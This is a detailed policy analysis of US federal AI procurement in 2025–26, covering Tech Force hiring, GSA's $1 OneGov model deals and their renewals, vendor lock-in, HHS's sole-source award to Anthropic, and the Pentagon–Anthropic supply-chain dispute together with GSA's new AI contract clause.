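Most of the figures in the table come from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). In a memo of 2 June, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that they could immediately hire from 1,829 qualified technology candidates through the Tech Force and similar schemes. The delay came after candidates had been found. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal use, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made hiring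 difficult. GSA temporarily put him on leave after the post.

OPM still expects to reach its goal, and it may, since the number at work rose roughly eightfold between June and November. Agencies are also getting their own versions of the programme. The Pentagon launched one in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Even so, 500 people equal about 3% of the net loss of technology workers in 2025. The comparison is rough, because many of those who left ran networks or older systems and some Tech Force engineers have rarer skills.

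How well new recruits help a government judge frontier models depends as much on the work they do as on how many there are. LawAI found that the Tech Force aimed largely to modernise old computer systems, and that its list of projects did not include evaluating or monitoring AI. LawAI recommended adding this work, partly because it might attract better applicants. Without it, the programme could give agencies much better software but leave them almost as dependent as before on what vendors tell them about their models.

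### What an evaluation engineer would give up

The Tech Force advertises pay of up to $200,000 a year, close to the legal cap on the ordinary federal pay scale. For an engineer who designs tests at a frontier developer, that may be far less than an employer in the industry spends on its staff. Anthropic's staff costs are $107,000 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year, which is more than six times the Tech Force maximum.

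This overstates what most engineers would lose, because a company's staff costs can include more than pay and a few very highly paid people raise the average. But even if this engineer's package were worth only a quarter of Anthropic's average, or about $320,000, the move would cut their pay by more than a third. The 6,000 applications show that plenty of people want the job at the federal salary, though the total doesn't indicate how many of them have built an evaluation of a frontier model.

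Much of the pay at technology companies comes as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares delivered in instalments that usually stop when the employee resigns. US law bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work, so OPM asked the Justice Department whether people on leave from a company could keep receiving shares they had already been promised.

The Justice Department concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that company employees who take government jobs can generally keep receiving shares they were awarded earlier. The Office of Personnel Management gave the example of an employee whose shares arrive every quarter for three years, under an award made before anyone had discussed government service. The Justice Department reasoned that such shares reward earlier work and encourage the employee to stay with the company. If the award were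 worth $900,000, the employee would receive $300,000 in shares during a year in government, more than the federal salary.

The opinion has limits. The department advised companies to make any discretionary share awards before they start choosing nominees, so that an award can't be a reward for joining the government. The opinion assumed a large, publicly traded company with many customers, and did not consider complications that might arise with shares in start-ups. It also assumed, at OPM's request, that members would stay out of any matter affecting their own company.

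### Short tours and permanent staff

Supporters of short tours argue that the government can't otherwise get current skills. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, and most people who have it work for AI companies. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, has said that people shouldn't have to choose between a whole career in government and a whole career outside it. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* makes a similar case, blaming slow hiring and uncompetitive pay. It proposes a "Tech Force Reserve" of experts who could help without interrupting their private careers.

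The old Digital Service hired mostly from the private sector, for tours that typically lasted two years, according to Fortune (2025). Its record suggests that short tours can bring good engineers into government, but not that tours are the only way to do so, and agencies have recently done little to test other ways. Brookings reported in April 2026 that it had counted just 160 federal listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. In 2024 alone, 318 listings specified AI skills.

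Critics say temporary experts take their knowledge with them when they leave. An engineer who built the hidden test for a benefits chatbot in 2026 could be gone by 2028, when the agency has to decide whether to renew the contract. The next engineer would need to know why the test contained those questions and which faults the vendor had promised to fix. Better records would help, but the departments GAO reviewed didn't require them. Brookings adds that officials who dislike a change can wait for the temporary staff to leave. Brookings supports tours as an addition to a permanent technical workforce.

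One way to retain technologists hired for fixed terms is to make it easy for them to move into permanent jobs. The US Digital Corps, a federal fellowship for early-career technologists, was designed to lead to a permanent job after two years. LawAI suggests that the president let Tech Force members move into permanent posts without competing against outside applicants again. But the dismissals of 2025 may make such offers less attractive. MeriTalk reported that the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on the federal workforce, warned that the dismissals may have discouraged top candidates.

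### The revolving door

The movement of staff between government and the companies it deals with is often called the revolving door. It brings in people who know how a product works and where it tends to fail, but it also gives them reasons to favour a past or future employer. This conflict of interest is unusually direct for Tech Force managers on leave from a company, because they still work for it and still receive its shares.

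Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that the Bush administration would not have let someone who held AI stock advise on AI. Another lawyer, Michael Fallings, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. Both spoke in March 2026, before the scheme had a track record, so they were objecting to the incentives, not to any known case of favouritism. OPM replies that members will work on separate technology projects and won't hold policymaking posts. The Justice Department suggested that a company with unusually close ties to an agency might avoid sending people there, but did not require it.

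Keeping secondees away from their own company's business works badly for AI purchasing, although it is a sensible protection. Suppose a manager on leave from OpenAI joins an agency that is choosing between OpenAI and Google. The decision affects OpenAI, so the manager has to stay out of it, and the agency loses its expert just when it needs one. The agency could avoid the conflict by assigning the manager to an old payroll system, but that would not help it choose a model. The rule also does not deal fully with younger recruits who own no shares. Someone who hopes to work for Google in two years may be reluctant to give its model a bad report.

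## Government-wide deals for frontier models at nominal prices

From August 2025, federal agencies could order several frontier models for about a dollar each, even if they had nobody able to compare them. GSA arranged the deals through its OneGov programme. The deals let agencies find out cheaply what the models could do, but they also let staff get used to products before the government knew what they would cost later.

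### What a dollar bought

GSA (2025) announced the first deal on 6 August 2025, offering any federal agency ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, for $1 for a year. Six days later GSA announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude and opened the offer to Congress and the courts. It added Google's Gemini at $0.47 later that month. In September it added Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at $0.42 for 18 months. In November GSA (2025) announced a price of $0.25 for Perplexity, an AI research service that can use several companies' models.

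| Product | What the price covered | Limits | Original end date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Every user in the agency, with 60 days of advanced models | Advanced models cost extra after 60 days | 30 September 2026 |
| Claude | The business version and a higher-security government version | Only the smaller Haiku and Sonnet models | 10 August 2026 |
| Gemini | Chatbot, enterprise search, research tools, image and video generation, ready-made agents | 1,000 users as standard, with more added free | 30 September 2026 |
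| Grok | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, plus help from xAI engineers | Higher usage limits and federal security features need a separate subscription | March 2027 |

Agencies ordered the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google products through Carahsoft, a reseller whose terms were narrower than GSA's announcements suggested. GSA had promised Anthropic's "frontier models", but Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* offered only Haiku and Sonnet, not the larger and more capable Opus. The government version of Claude also lacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a help page from the company. Carahsoft's ChatGPT purchase guide equated 60 days of "unlimited" advanced models with 100 million usage credits, and offered more for sale. Every ChatGPT order ended on 30 September 2026 whatever its start date, so an agency that joined in June got less than four months.

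The $1 products listed in Carahsoft's guides did not include either company's programming interface (API), which lets an agency's own software send requests to a model. An agency could therefore give its staff a chatbot for a dollar, but a benefits office that wanted to build a public chatbot on the same model would have had to buy API access separately.

Sources disagree on whether Claude cost $1 per agency or $1 per user. GSA's announcement gave the price per agency, but GSA's later web page, *OneGov IT*, and FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) both list it as "$1 per User". Anthropic's help page mentions "$1/month". The best evidence is the terms set by the reseller, Carahsoft, because agencies ordered under its contract. Its original offer and its later purchase guide, *GSA OneGov Initiative*, both set the price per organisation. ChatGPT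 almost certainly cost $1 per agency. In the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, a GSA spokesperson explained that an agency would pay $1 whether it had 1,000 users or 5,000.

Agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, according to GSA official Birgit Smeltzer, quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). The number of agencies that ordered is probably lower, since one agency could order several products.

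### How a low price can become expensive

Every answer from a frontier model costs money to compute, so a dollar can't cover a year of service for thousands of people. A company might accept the loss for the publicity, to learn what government customers want, or because it expects to earn the money back once they depend on the product.

One version of this strategy is "buying in", as defined in section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. A company buys in if it bids below its expected costs and expects to recover the loss later, either by increasing the value of the contract or by winning follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. Contracting officers should reduce the risk by getting a price commitment for as much of the programme as is practical. An agency buying a chatbot for one year could ask for an option on the second and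 third years at a price fixed from the start.

The $1 deals clearly fit the first half of the definition. The second half depends on what the companies expected, which outsiders don't know. But the later prices were mostly unspecified. OpenAI had said in 2025 that after the first year agencies would have to sign a paid agreement or stop using the product, and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on affordable pricing, according to FedScoop. Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* says customers "must renew at a per user price" but doesn't give the price.

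The rule also gives buyers of commercial software little protection. It requires contracting officers to stop a company from recovering its losses through follow-on contracts only where those contracts are subject to cost analysis, which examines what the work costs the seller. Agencies usually judge commercial products by market prices instead.

A supplier can raise its price at renewal because of switching costs, the money and effort a customer must spend to move to a competitor. Suppose it would cost an agency $200 per person to move 10,000 staff to another chatbot, counting training, rewritten instructions and lost time. The current supplier could then charge up to $200 more per person than its rival, or $2 million in total, and switching would still save the agency nothing in the first year. A good negotiator would still threaten to leave, but the supplier can also estimate the switching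 costs and judge whether the threat is credible.

Switching costs build up as an agency connects a model to its files and software, or adjusts instructions until that model follows them reliably. They also grow as staff save projects, learn the product's quirks and redesign their work around it. Over time the agency may no longer have staff who can do the work without the tool or judge a replacement. OMB's terms on portable data and models reduce the technical work of switching, but do much less about habits or lost skills.

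In economic theory, a low introductory price can still be good for the buyer. Sellers that expect to profit from locked-in customers may compete for them by giving up much of that future profit in early discounts. GSA attracted five such offers within four months, and an agency could accept more than one. The buyer gains if the early discount is worth more than the later overcharge, but this is hard to judge because nobody has published the later price.

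### Tillipman's warning and GSA's reply

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, applied the idea of buying-in to OneGov in a March 2026 paper. She argues that a nominal price makes a purchase look exciting and low-risk, but the real costs come later. When the promotion ends, an agency that wants to leave must pay for another product and undo months of dependence on the old one. She predicts that agencies will lose the leverage they have today when the deals come up for renewal.

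Tillipman is mainly concerned about behavioural lock-in, and doesn't think the deals necessarily tie agencies to one product technically. She told a webinar in August 2026 that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account with its saved projects. Cancelling an agency's chatbot can also create a security problem, because some staff may paste official documents into a personal one. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation hadn't approved.

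Her remedies would mostly apply before an agency adopts a product, because she thinks exit rights are difficult to negotiate afterwards. The contract would fix the price after the promotion ends. The agency would run its pilot within set limits and track how dependent its work became on the tool. GSA would require every company in OneGov to publish its terms for the product's whole life in the same format, so that agencies could compare second-year prices.

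GSA replies that agencies lose more leverage by buying separately. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, told the same webinar that fragmented buying leaves agencies with different terms and without the government's combined bargaining power. GSA also denies on its *OneGov IT* page that the programme creates lock-in. It says agencies can still choose other products and must still follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes and documenting that competitors had a fair chance.

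GSA also defends the deals as trials. In GSA's announcement of the OpenAI renewal, Stanton said agencies had wanted to try new technology before committing to a long-term purchase. Geoffrey Sage, a NASA procurement official, gave this some support in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), calling OneGov "tremendous" for proving the value of AI. Smeltzer added that some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA. According to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, agency technology leaders praised the cheaper and simpler purchases as OneGov approached its first anniversary, but were confused about how the programme worked.

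Pooled buying probably helped GSA get low prices, because each company wanted access to the entire federal workforce. But agencies place their own orders and none has to buy, so GSA can't promise a developer a particular volume or threaten to take all the government's business elsewhere. Its leverage should be greatest while developers are competing for new customers, which is when Tillipman wants it to settle the later terms.

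The argument about trials is also sound in principle, because an agency learns far more from using a model on its own work than from reading the developer's brochure. But a trial can help an agency decide whether to renew only if someone records which tasks improved and estimates what would have happened without the tool. GSA's own buying advice, *Buy SI*, recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results, but a price of $1 for everyone gives a department little financial reason to start small. Agencies can also try several models on USAi, GSA's shared platform.

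### The protest over the $1 deals

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells generative AI products to government, tried to stop the deals soon after GSA announced them. On 15 August 2025 it filed protests with GAO against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. GAO audits agencies and also hears complaints from companies that think an agency broke purchasing law. Ask Sage later challenged the Google agreement on similar grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

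Ask Sage argued that unlimited use for $1 didn't match commercial practice, risked lock-in and would hinder later competition. It also claimed that the products didn't meet federal security requirements. Its chief executive, Chaillan, said in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that the dollar bought only the user interface, and that agencies would have to pay regular fees to use the secure models. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in this argument, since it can't easily sell a chatbot to an agency that already has one for $1. Carahsoft's terms for Claude contradict part of the security claims, because the $1 offer included a version that met FedRAMP's strictest security requirements.

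GAO dismissed both protests on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether the prices were improper. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), the decision on OpenAI, found that GSA had not awarded a new contract. Carahsoft's existing contract already offered ChatGPT Enterprise, and GSA had only modified the price list. GAO treats such changes as contract administration, which it generally does not review. The decision on Claude, also titled GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), used the same reasoning.

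GAO makes an exception when a change goes so far beyond the original contract that the agency should have held a new competition. Ask Sage tried to use this exception, but only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract can use it. Ask Sage was a supplier to Carahsoft, which sold Ask Sage's products under the same contract as ChatGPT and Claude, so GAO considered the harm to Ask Sage's sales too indirect. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) also reported that GAO had not ruled on the allegations.

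The outcome makes similar deals hard to challenge, because a rival that sells through the same reseller can't bring this kind of protest, even though it has the strongest reason to object to the price. That leaves much of the checking to GSA, which negotiated the deal.

### Testing the savings claim

In September 2026 GSA put the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion and said the agreements had expanded access to AI for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The savings come to about $400 per employee. GSA didn't explain in its announcement which prices it used for comparison.

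One possible baseline is the $191 per user per year that agencies would previously have paid for ChatGPT Enterprise under GSA's contract. For 3.5 million employees, that comes to about $670 million, less than half of the claimed $1.4 billion saving. GSA could reach $1.4 billion at this price by counting about two chatbots per employee. It could also get there with fewer than two million seats of Claude for Government, which has a list price of $60 per seat per month, or $720 a year.

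These calculations count everyone who could use a tool, including people who never opened it. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over one million users across federal, state and local government. Even if all of them were federal employees, a million users at $191 each would be worth $191 million. Adding a million active users each for Claude and Gemini, a generous assumption, would bring the total to $573 million.

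The cash saving is likely to be smaller still. A department that would have bought 2,000 subscriptions without the promotion saved only the price of those 2,000, even if it then gave the tool to 50,000 people. The other 48,000 may have found it useful, but the department would not otherwise have paid for their subscriptions. GSA could resolve much of the uncertainty about savings by publishing its baseline prices and the number of active users for each product.

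### The renewals

GSA's first big renewal was with OpenAI. For 27 months from 1 October 2026, agencies pay half the normal rate for each token, the unit of text used to meter a model's use. They pay no access fee and have no minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can use the deal too. OpenAI says the platform fee would otherwise be $15 a month and the discount applies to "eligible first-party usage", which may exclude models that an agency reaches through another company's cloud.

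Anthropic extended its $1 offer twice, first to the end of September and then to the end of October. On 27 October it announced a 40% discount, which GSA lists as running until January 2029. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says the discount covers the business and government versions of Claude and, for the first time, the API. Weekly use of the government version had grown about eightfold since February.

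Anthropic also estimated that the discounts would save the government $1 billion. A 40% discount saves that much on purchases that would normally total $2.5 billion, so if the estimate covers the whole deal, it implies that governments will spend about $1.5 billion. The savings estimate is better evidence of how much Anthropic expects to sell than of what governments would otherwise have paid.

Google has kept its nominal price for longer, and Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reported a second extension, to 28 February 2027. The Grok and Perplexity offers run until March 2027. An agency that finds ChatGPT or Claude too expensive can still move to a product that costs less than 50 cents. This weakens Tillipman's claim that leverage would disappear at renewal, but an agency that moved to Gemini in December 2026 might have to negotiate again within three months.

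Both companies still charge less than their normal rates, so the new prices do not look like the extortionate renewals that buying-in rules are meant to prevent. GSA describes the OpenAI terms as "stable, discounted pricing". The 50% discount is stable, but the announcement mentions no ceiling on the token price. An agency's bill would still rise if OpenAI raised its normal price or released a model that used twice as many tokens for the same task.

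A most-favoured-customer clause would require a developer to give the government the lowest price it offers anyone. Neither GSA's announcement of the OpenAI deal nor Anthropic's announcement of its own deal mentions one. GSA judges prices from market research, past prices and federal spending data. It can easily compare an offer with a public price list, but finding out a large bank's private discount is much harder.

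The two announcements don't mention a duty to report usage to GSA either. Greg Barbaccia, then federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected companies to bring figures on usage and costs to the renewal talks. Agencies need the same figures broken down by office and task to decide what to keep buying. GSA advises them to set usage limits and regularly review consumption reports.

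Metered bills are difficult to predict even with good reports. The research firm Gartner, cited by FedScoop, says vendors aren't transparent about how they calculate and bill token use. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warned that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. A person who asks a chatbot for an occasional summary uses few tokens, but a programming agent may read thousands of lines of code, write a change, run tests and start again, using tokens at every step.

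### The bill for an agency of 10,000 people

The yearly bill for an agency with 10,000 employees could look like this.

| Pricing | Assumption | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | $1 for the whole agency | $1 |
| Earlier ChatGPT Enterprise price | $191 for each employee | $1.91 million |
| Claude for Government list price | $60 per month for each employee | $7.2 million |
| Tokens, ordinary chat only | 7,000 light users and 3,000 regular users | $1.11 million |
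| Tokens, some programming agents | 7,000 light, 2,500 regular and 500 heavy users | $3.96 million |
| Tokens, more programming agents | 7,000 light, 2,000 regular and 1,000 heavy users | $6.81 million |

The token figures are based on simple, invented assumptions. A light user consumes one million tokens a month, a regular user ten million and a heavy user 200 million. The normal price averages $5 per million tokens, and the agency pays half. A light user costs the agency $2.50 a month, a regular user $25 and a heavy user $500. Real prices differ between models, and developers usually charge more for the text a model generates than for the text it is given.

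If staff use the model only for ordinary chat, metering is cheaper than the old subscription, because the agency pays little for people who rarely log in. If 500 people, or 5% of the staff, are heavy users, they account for about three-quarters of the bill. If another 500 start using programming agents, the bill rises by 72%, even with no new hires and the same discount.

The higher bill could still be worth paying. If 500 programmers each used $500 worth of tokens a month, each would need to save only a few hours a month to cover the cost. But the agency would have to know whether they were saving those hours, and its budget office would need a year's notice of a cost that could change within weeks. A spending limit prevents an unexpected bill, but a poorly chosen one could stop the tool during urgent work.

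Paying per seat makes budgeting easier. If the same agency bought the government version of Claude for only the 4,000 people who needed it, the list price would be $2.88 million a year. Anthropic says its 40% discount covers this product. If the discount applied to seats, the price would fall to about $1.73 million. But GSA describes it as a discount on tokens, so an agency would need to check which charge it reduces before choosing between the two.

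### The health department's award to Anthropic

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic made its $1 offer. On 19 October 2026, less than two weeks before the extended promotion was due to end, the department said it intended to give Anthropic a contract without competition. It called this a limited award to keep the service running until it could hold a competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026).

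Federal agencies can make such a sole-source award when only one company can meet their needs. HHS listed its needs as chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. Several companies sell products with these features, but the department defined the requirement as continuity of its existing Claude deployment, which only Anthropic could provide. Under that reasoning, any product an agency has already installed could qualify for a sole-source award.

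Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. If switching was too expensive or too much trouble, she said, the department had negotiated badly despite the warnings. She also called the notice a questionable use of sole-sourcing, because avoiding inconvenience isn't a normal justification for it.

HHS had reasonable grounds for a short bridging contract. GSA didn't announce the new Anthropic terms until eight days after the notice, and withdrawing a tool from an entire department at the end of the month could have disrupted a lot of work. But HHS had known since it adopted Claude that the offer would expire, and Anthropic had already extended it twice. The department could have used those months to compare Claude with other products. The award therefore shows poor planning as well as lock-in, and the notice alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

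The Food and Drug Administration, another part of HHS, had started moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. This suggests that HHS could leave a vendor when it had no choice, though changing the model behind one chatbot may be easier than changing the habits of a whole department.

HHS plans to replace the interim award with an agreement that lets several frontier developers compete for its orders. In October, FedScoop could not establish whether that competition had started. If HHS again asks for continuity with Claude, the other bidders will have little chance. HHS could instead describe the work its staff need to do and test each model on it, which would show how much switching would cost.

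## The Anthropic dispute and the government's new AI contract clause

In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. A week later GSA published a draft contract clause that would have given agencies buying through GSA almost the same freedom the Pentagon had wanted. Both concern who decides how a government may use a model it has bought.

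### The 2025 agreements

The Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's agreement covered two years of work to integrate AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Having four suppliers should have made it easier to drop any one of them.

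However, Claude was already well established in US intelligence and defence agencies, which had used it since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects.

Anthropic sold Claude with a usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with the model. The policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The Pentagon signed the 2025 agreement with both limits in force.

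A buyer that needs a model without such limits should say so before it signs, while it can still pick another bidder. In August 2025, the department published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI. Within five months it was in a dispute with Anthropic, which Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues revealed a conflicted strategy.

### From a contract term to a ban

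In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans. For three months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

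Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

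The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside their military work. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi, its shared AI platform, and from its catalogue of approved vendors. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

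Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: paused the president's directive | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
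| Main ruling | 27 August: designation and wider ban unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Practical effect | Civilian agencies can use Claude | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

After the March injunction, GSA restored Anthropic to its platform and catalogue. The D.C. Circuit was more cautious about interfering with the military. In April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

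The main rulings can both stand because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that the court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that because "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", it means deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

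On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

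### Who decides which uses are allowed

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic. Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and officials who answer to an elected president carry them out. If suppliers could add their own prohibitions, a company's chief executive could block an operation that Congress and the courts allow. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it supplies a critical model and keeps control over lawful uses.

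Michael's memo justifying the designation gave an example of this uncertainty. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to Palantir, a defence software company, and to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

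Anthropic defended each limit separately. On autonomous killing, it argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. A supplier is well placed to judge this. Few people would accuse an aircraft maker of setting defence policy if it refused to certify a plane for a dangerous manoeuvre.

Anthropic's argument about surveillance was partly technical too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Anthropic also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but elected legislators have a better claim than a supplier to decide whether the law is adequate. Anthropic can still refuse to sell Claude for that purpose, as long as the buyer knows this before signing.

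Nobody in the California case disputed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. The legal fight is about the penalties the government added. Judge Rita Lin ruled that Hegseth and the president had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, without the notice and hearing the Constitution requires. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term.

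Penalizing developers that refuse its demands could leave the government less well informed. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a supply-chain risk too. That gives a developer a reason not to disclose tasks its model does badly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

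The government's case relied very little on tests of the model. Its whole rationale in the California case was set out in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government originally claimed that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on military systems. By August it had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic can't see directly how the Pentagon uses Claude, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there.

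The D.C. Circuit majority found a different source of risk, which is that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. But OpenAI and Google also train every new version of their models. A buyer that tested each new version before installing it, and kept the old one running in the meantime, would have some protection against this risk from all three companies.

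### What it takes to stop using Claude

GSA removed Claude from its platform and catalogue almost immediately, but agencies' own systems were harder to change. The Food and Drug Administration began moving its Elsa chatbot to Gemini. Some of the other agencies that Anthropic sued took no relevant action, or only interim measures, before the court intervened. They may have barely used Claude, or may have expected the order not to last. The 27 days between the directive and the injunction therefore provide little evidence of how hard it would have been for civilian agencies to stop using Claude.

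The Pentagon depended on Claude more deeply. To replace it, the department first had to find out where it was used. Contractors supply products that contain Claude or that they built with it, so the Pentagon can rely on the model even where it has no contract with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit accepted that checking every possible use by each prime contractor would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty". An up-to-date inventory would have avoided much of that work.

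The department then needed another model cleared for the same classified information. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from. Any that already held the right clearances could have started quickly, but a company that had to start the vetting from scratch and took as long as Anthropic did would have needed three times the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. After that, the department would still face the usual switching costs.

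The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude from its systems was 2 September. More than three weeks later, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the D.C. Circuit's ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude. If her wording is exact, the removal was unfinished and the department had missed its own deadline, but this is thin evidence.

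The government's own conduct is better evidence of dependence. Before calling Claude a security risk, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to keep supplying it. The Pentagon required Anthropic to continue providing Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. It also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, telling the company "we are very close here". In August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin took some of this as evidence that officials didn't fear sabotage. It also suggests that the government couldn't easily do without Anthropic, though Hegseth's threat may have been a bargaining tactic.

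### GSA's clause from draft to final text

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001 in its purchasing regulation, would settle many of these questions in advance for agencies that buy through GSA contracts. It gives contracting officers standard wording for AI, which officials had told GAO they wanted.

GSA first circulated a draft of the clause in January 2026 and an informal version in March (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). It released the March version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. Contractors at first had only two weeks to comment (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). The January draft shows that GSA was working on this before the government banned Anthropic, although the dispute may have influenced the clause's wording.

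GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and the final text at the end of September, to take effect on 19 October.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except as minor features or in common products | Language models the government buys, including AI features in document tools |
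| Data ownership | Government owns what it enters, what the model produces and any custom work. No training on government data | Same, plus protection for the contractor's existing material and a ban on selling government data | Broader protection for contractors' material, and a definition covering information that reveals how the government works |
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose. No refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Only the purposes in the contract or order | Clause overrides conflicting vendor terms. Government can suspend use at any time |
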